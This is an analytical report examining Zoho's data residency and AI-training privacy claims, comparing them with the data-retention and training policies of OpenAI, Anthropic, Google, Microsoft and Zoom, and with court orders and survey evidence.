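
### Where Zoho stores data and runs its models

Data residency means the country or region where a company's data are stored and processed. Data sovereignty is about whose laws and decisions govern the data, wherever they are. Zoho's executives often say "sovereignty" when they are offering residency. When Zoho opened data centres in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, for example, its chief executive, Shailesh Davey, said that storing data locally would strengthen "data sovereignty", according to Computer Weekly's *Zoho opens its first UAE datacentres to boost cloud adoption*. Zoho also used the term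 "digital sovereignty" in its 2024 announcement of data centres in Toronto and Montreal, as Jackson notes. In Dell's customer story, Ramamoorthy used the narrower and more accurate phrase "in-country data hosting commitments".

Data residency is valuable in itself because some rules require companies to store certain data locally, and a business that operates in several countries may have to satisfy several sets of rules. Mad Science, a Montreal-based children's education company that operates in ten countries, told Jackson that this was one of its reasons for choosing Zoho. The customer still has to choose the right region. Zoho preselects a country at sign-up from the user's IP address, so someone who opens a company's account while travelling could store its data in the wrong region. According to Zoho's *Feature availability across data centers*, customers can email Zoho to move an account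 later.

A local data centre may not have the chips to run a language model. In September 2025 Ramamoorthy told SecurityBrief Australia that Zoho had its AI hardware in the US, but its other data centres were getting it "really slow" because of scarce GPUs and import limits. Two months earlier, Constellation Research's *Zoho makes big AI move with launch of Zia LLM* had reported that Zia LLM was running in the US, India and Europe. Both accounts could be true if the Indian and European sites had some chips but not enough.

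Zoho's documents list different regions. The CRM architecture page still lists the US, India and Europe as the regions where Zia LLM runs. *Zia Models*, a help page about the CRM system's generative features, lists those features as available in Australia, Canada and Japan as well. Customers can run them on a Zoho-hosted model or an outside one. *Zoho Key Services (ZKS)*, a help page for ManageEngine's monitoring service Site24x7, has a third list, which covers the regions where customers can choose a Zoho-hosted model.

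| Region where the customer's data are stored | Zia LLM runs there | Generative features in Zoho CRM | Zoho-hosted model in Site24x7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, India, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, Canada | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Not listed | Yes | No |
| UK, China | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia, UAE | Not listed | Not listed | No |

A CRM customer in Toronto who uses a Zoho-hosted model to summarise notes would have to ask Zoho which model processes them and where. Zoho may have installed Zia LLM in Canada without updating its architecture page, or it may run an open model such as Llama there. It could also send the notes to another of its regions, but that would break its promise on the same page to keep data used as context for AI in the customer's region. The Site24x7 list makes a local model somewhat more likely, although Zoho could offer a model to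 Canadian customers without running it in Canada.

Several other features send requests outside the customer's region, according to Zoho's list of sub-processors. All ten services in its AI table process data in the US, nine of them for customers whose data are stored in India. Many also cover customers in Australia, Canada or Japan. For instance, Zoho People, the HR app, sends Japanese customers' prompts and uploaded files to the US. None of the ten entries applies to customers in the EU region.

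Zoho CRM is not in that table, but its call recordings can also leave the customer's country. An outside company transcribes them in the US for customers in India, Canada, Saudi Arabia, Japan and Australia, and in the EU for European customers. This contradicts the statement on the CRM architecture page that customer data do "not pass through third-party cloud environments". The narrower claim that Zia's predictions and generated text stay in the region could still be true if the customer has not chosen an outside model.

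Customers in newer regions may have to choose between data residency and AI features. In Japan, Site24x7 offers OpenAI's models but no Zoho-hosted one, so customers who use the built-in option send data to the US. In the UAE, it offers neither. Asked about AI sovereignty, Prabhakar told Computer Weekly that Zoho was still looking into it: "We will look at it and we will do it".

### Foreign laws and local data

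Even if every request stayed in Toronto, a foreign court might be able to demand the data. The best-known such power is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* explains that earlier US law let the authorities demand data held within the country. The Act extended this to data held overseas in the "possession, custody, or control" of a provider that the law covers. Moving the data to a server abroad therefore doesn't exempt it if the provider still controls it.

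The CLOUD Act probably applies to Zoho even though Zoho is Indian. The Act covers any service provider with operations in the US, according to AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has an interest in saying this, because it suggests that foreign rivals are no safer. But Zoho does have substantial US operations, and its *List of Group entities* shows that a company in Pleasanton, California, runs its US data centres.

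It is less clear whether a US court could reach the data of Zoho's European customers. A Dutch company in the group runs the EU data centres, and Zoho could argue that its Californian company does not control the data in them. This might depend on whether staff in California can get into those systems or direct the people who can. Encryption would not settle the question either, because Zoho must be able to decrypt records for its AI to read them.

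The practical risk seems small so far. Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* says there are no documented cases of foreign authorities accessing Canadian companies' data in cloud services, and that the Act does not create surveillance powers. The law firm also warns that storing data in Canada or using a Canadian provider does not guarantee that foreign courts cannot reach the data. AWS says it has not given the US government any business or government content stored outside the US since it began reporting the figure in 2020.

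Zoho's Indian ownership raises the same question about another government. Its main Indian company is a sub-processor for both its US and Dutch companies, so it may handle data from either region. Indian courts have authority over that company, though their power over data held abroad may be limited. Prabhakar told Computer Weekly that Zoho's "local entity conforms with Australian law" and that Australian customers see its Indian ownership as a refreshing change. Both may be true, but the parent company is still subject to Indian law.

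Local contracts have a similar limit. Canadian customers sign with a Canadian Zoho company under Ontario law, according to Zoho's list of contracting entities. This lets the insurer sue Zoho in a convenient court, but the contract does not bind a government that did not sign it. A Canadian or European business that wants to depend less on American technology companies could still reasonably choose Zoho, though it would instead rely partly on an Indian company that also has a US branch.

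## How the position compares with the practice of large AI vendors

Ramamoorthy argues for running models in-house partly because he distrusts model providers, the companies that run models for other firms' software. In the April 2023 interview with Singh, he warned of "loopholes" in how OpenAI collects and shares data, and said that users' IP addresses and activity on the site might reach third parties for business purposes. In September 2025 he told SecurityBrief Australia that "we never know" how a provider could be using the data. "Never send data to the ML model provider," he advises in CIOTechOutlook's *How Explainable AI, Causal Models, & Gen AI Integration are Reshaping Enterprise Analytics*.

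Taken literally, that advice rules out things Zoho does, such as sending Bigin customers' emails to OpenAI. But his next sentence was "If data is shared, it can only be used by the company", which may mean sharing is acceptable if the provider uses the data only for the company that sent it.

Ramamoorthy complains that software companies give too much of their profit to such providers. That explains why Zoho would want its own model, but high prices don't make customer data any less safe with OpenAI.

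### Consumer accounts and business accounts

Part of the 2023 criticism was already out of date when Ramamoorthy made it. On 1 March 2023, OpenAI stopped training on data sent through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses to call its models, unless the customer opts in. Ramamoorthy mentioned this change to Singh and called it "promising". OpenAI's page on API data now begins "Your data is your data", the same words Ramamoorthy used in February 2024 to describe Zoho's position. By 2025, then, "we never know" was true only in the sense that customers cannot see what happens on a provider's servers, including Zoho's.

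For consumer accounts, by contrast, OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may train on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Google does the same under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as does Microsoft with consumer Copilot. Anthropic adopted the same default in 2025 with its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. All four defaults fall short of the explicit consent Ramamoorthy asked for.

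The table also includes Zoom, the video-meeting company, as a business-software rival to Zoho.

| Vendor | Consumer accounts | Business accounts and API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out. Keeps chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No training unless the customer opts in. API logs kept up to 30 days by default |
| Anthropic | Trains unless the user switches it off. Keeps chats for five years if training is on, otherwise 30 days | Consumer training terms do not apply. Newest models: logs kept at least 30 days by default |
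| Google | Trains unless the user turns off Keep Activity. Keeps chats for 18 months by default, and those that staff review for up to three years | Separate terms for work accounts |
| Microsoft | Trains unless the user opts out. Keeps chats for 18 months by default | No training of foundation models on Microsoft 365 content. Separate terms for work accounts |
| Zoom, terms of 11 August 2023 | No training on calls, chats or attachments | Same |

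The Microsoft 365 entry comes from Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024). Jackson describes the same pattern across the industry, with providers promising not to train their own foundation models on customer data from their enterprise services. A business that pays for the right kind of account therefore gets much the same promise about training from OpenAI as from Zoho.

The consumer defaults still matter to businesses because employees have personal accounts. If a salesperson at the insurer pastes a client's notes into a free ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train on them, regardless of the insurer's contract. Mad Science, the children's education company, has ChatGPT Enterprise at its headquarters but tells staff not to enter proprietary content into it. Its vice president of finance told Jackson that he knew of OpenAI's promises but was not ready to rely on them.

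Feedback features also create loopholes, which Ramamoorthy did not name. A ChatGPT user who has opted out of training and then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down may give OpenAI the entire conversation for training. At Google, feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats, along with uploaded files and content from connected apps, and Google keeps material seen by its reviewers for up to three years. A user could easily give feedback without knowing this. Feedback in Zoho CRM raises the same problem.

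His point about IP addresses also has some basis. OpenAI separates "customer content" from "system data", such as account details, metadata and usage statistics, and its promise to store data in a chosen region covers only customer content. But Zoho collects usage data too, so this is a weak reason to prefer Zoho.

### Terms that change

A vendor's terms protect a customer only until the vendor changes them. Zoom changed its terms in March 2023, and according to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, many users took months to notice. The terms gave Zoom a perpetual licence to use customer content for purposes that included machine learning and training. Zoom also said in the terms that it would not train its AI models on audio, video or chat "without your consent", but did not explain whether accepting the terms counted as consent.

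Zoom's first reply to the criticism, in August, made this worse. The company pointed to the setting that lets an account owner switch on AI features, but agreeing to use a feature is different from agreeing to train it. The other people in a meeting could only accept the AI features or leave, and a clinic could have consented on behalf of its patients. A few days later Zoom changed its terms again and ruled out training its own or other companies' models on customers' communications. The case supports Ramamoorthy's suspicion of vague terms, although it also shows that customers can get bad terms reversed quickly. Zoom, like Zoho, sells business software, so the risk is not limited to model providers.

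Anthropic's consumer terms moved in the other direction, from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, records that the company previously trained on users' conversations only if they enabled this, and now does so unless they disable it. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms. Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice, and it did make existing users choose a setting before they could continue using the service. Microsoft's opt-out has become narrower. In 2024 the company told Axios that opting out would exclude "past, present, and future" data from training, but its current help page mentions only future conversations.

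None of these consumer changes affected business accounts. But in June 2026 Anthropic changed its business terms on how long it keeps data. Under *Covered Models*, it keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days when customers use its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, including through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Some business customers previously had zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them.

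Anthropic required data logs for security, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI executive gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about what security tools can detect in another. Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the requirement, and they did. It then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let a business keep the logs in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that when the automated system flags something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it.

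PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the system was meant to help protect the privacy of customer data at Salesforce, Zoho's much larger rival in CRM software. This is probably the best evidence for Ramamoorthy's view of model providers. A software company that builds on someone else's model has to accept the provider's data rules or negotiate them, and so do its customers. Zoho avoids this wherever its features run on Zia LLM.

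OpenAI used the dispute to advertise its own zero retention. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. But zero retention needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may withdraw it for particular models and customers after written notice. OpenAI may then keep content that its software flags as a possible violation and let its staff read it. The difference between the two companies is therefore smaller than OpenAI's announcement suggests.

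### The court order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court order can also make a provider keep data longer than its usual deletion schedule allows. On 13 May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to search the logs for evidence. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, pointed out that the order covered even temporary chats and the API outputs of paying customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

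According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. It therefore affected small firms on Team plans but not large companies on Enterprise plans. OpenAI said it stored the data separately, restricted access to a small legal and security team, and did not change its policy on training.

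The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the news publishers had listed, including the domain of the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald.

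The case gives Ramamoorthy's position limited support. It shows that a provider can be unable to keep a 30-day deletion promise even when it wants to, and OpenAI's terms allow longer retention when the law requires it. But a court could give Zoho a similar order, since Zoho also has a US company. Zero retention protected OpenAI's customers better than any promise not to train on their data could have, because it left no data to preserve.

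### Bringing your own key

Since 2023 Zoho has let customers use outside models inside its software through "bring your own key". An administrator opens an account with a provider such as OpenAI, gets an access key and enters it in Zoho's settings. Zoho's software then uses the key to send requests to the provider, which treats them as coming from the customer's account.

Zoho's promise on training does not extend to these requests. Zoho says in its WorkDrive policy that it vets the providers it supports, but that their own terms govern how they handle data and whether they train on it. The customer is responsible for reading those terms. If an insurer used an ordinary OpenAI key, OpenAI would not train on its data by default and would keep logs for up to 30 days. The court order would probably also have covered the insurer's outputs from the summer of 2025. Another provider's terms could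 be quite different.

Sundaram told Jackson that, as a safeguard, outside models are sent field names and anonymised data. The WorkDrive policy does not mention this safeguard, so a customer should not rely on it when using WorkDrive. Removing names would not always protect people, since a note about the only dentist in a small town identifies that dentist.

Zoho's bring-your-own-key option lets customers choose a stronger model, and offering it doesn't show that Zoho is insincere. But it does change "never send data" to something closer to "read the provider's terms before you send data", which OpenAI's business customers also have to do.

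### Checking a vendor's promise

Customers have no direct way to see whether a vendor has trained on their records. The insurer could plant an invented client in its database and later try to make a shared model reproduce the details. But Noor and colleagues found that models rarely repeat a detail they have seen only once, so a failure to reproduce the details would prove little. The test also would not detect any general skill the model had gained from the records.

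So the insurer has to rely on indirect checks, and the most basic is a contract. OpenAI signs data processing agreements with business customers, and Zoho has terms for products such as Zia Agents. The insurer can sue if it finds out that the vendor has broken the contract. The GDPR also requires a vendor that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits, but a small insurer is unlikely to have the staff to inspect how a software company assembles its training data.

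Most customers therefore depend on audits that the vendor arranges. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor tests a company's controls over a period of time, and several ISO certificates for security and privacy management. These are good evidence that a company controls who can open customer data, but they may not show that customer data stayed out of training sets. A careful buyer would ask OpenAI or Zoho whether the auditor examined the systems that collect training data.

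Technical controls can replace some of the trust that customers place in a vendor. If OpenAI stores content encrypted with keys that only the customer holds, its staff cannot read the stored copy. The model still has to process the unencrypted text to answer, so the keys protect only the stored copy. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens retained data, and the reviewer cannot alter the log. It also offers eligible customers their own audit logs.

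Courts and regulators usually act after something has gone wrong. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that OpenAI misled them about outside companies reviewing conversations. Such a lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents customers would not otherwise see. Zoho's home regulator, India's Data Protection Board, still lacked the members it needed to act.

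Zoho is no easier to verify than OpenAI on any of these counts. Its advantage is that customers who use only Zoho-hosted models have one company to check, rather than the two or more involved when software is built on an outside model.

### A survey of Indian businesses

Zoho has also offered survey evidence that businesses care about privacy. It commissioned the analyst firm Arion Research to survey 554 business professionals in India, across industries and company sizes. Zoho (2025) announced that 71% of Indian organisations had strengthened their privacy measures after adopting AI. Ramamoorthy said the study showed "a very deliberate trend" and gave Zoho "validation for our approach".

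The survey also found that 92% of organisations had a privacy team or officer, and 56% tried to minimise the data they used for AI training. Respondents named training AI models on customer interactions as a high-risk activity, along with collecting biometric data and storing customer data in the cloud, which is Zoho's own business. The finding about training on customer interactions is the closest to Ramamoorthy's position, but Zoho's announcement gives no percentage for it.

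If the sample were random, the margin of error on the 71% would be about four percentage points. Zoho's announcement does not explain how Arion chose the respondents, so the real uncertainty could be much larger. Respondents were also describing their own employers, and some of the answers look inflated: 65% of organisations reportedly spend more than a fifth of their IT budget on protecting privacy. Even if 71% did strengthen their privacy measures after adopting AI, India's 2023 data protection law may have been the reason.

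Arion's chief executive, Michael Fauscette, said the findings "debunk the myth" that privacy protection slows AI adoption. A single survey cannot show this, especially when 93% of the organisations had already adopted AI. If anything, the survey suggests the opposite, since 41% still reported privacy and security concerns as a burden.

The survey is reasonable evidence that many Indian professionals say their employers take privacy seriously, but it is poor evidence of demand for what Zoho sells. Zoho announced no results on whether businesses would pay more, or accept a weaker model, to keep their data out of training.

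The reaction to Anthropic's 30-day rule is better evidence of demand, because customers objected to a real product and the company changed it. They mostly objected to retention, though, and large regulated firms may care more about this than small businesses do. Customers could have kept zero retention by staying on older Claude models, but they pressed for a change instead, which suggests they wanted both control over their data and access to the strongest models. Zoho's own small models cannot offer both.
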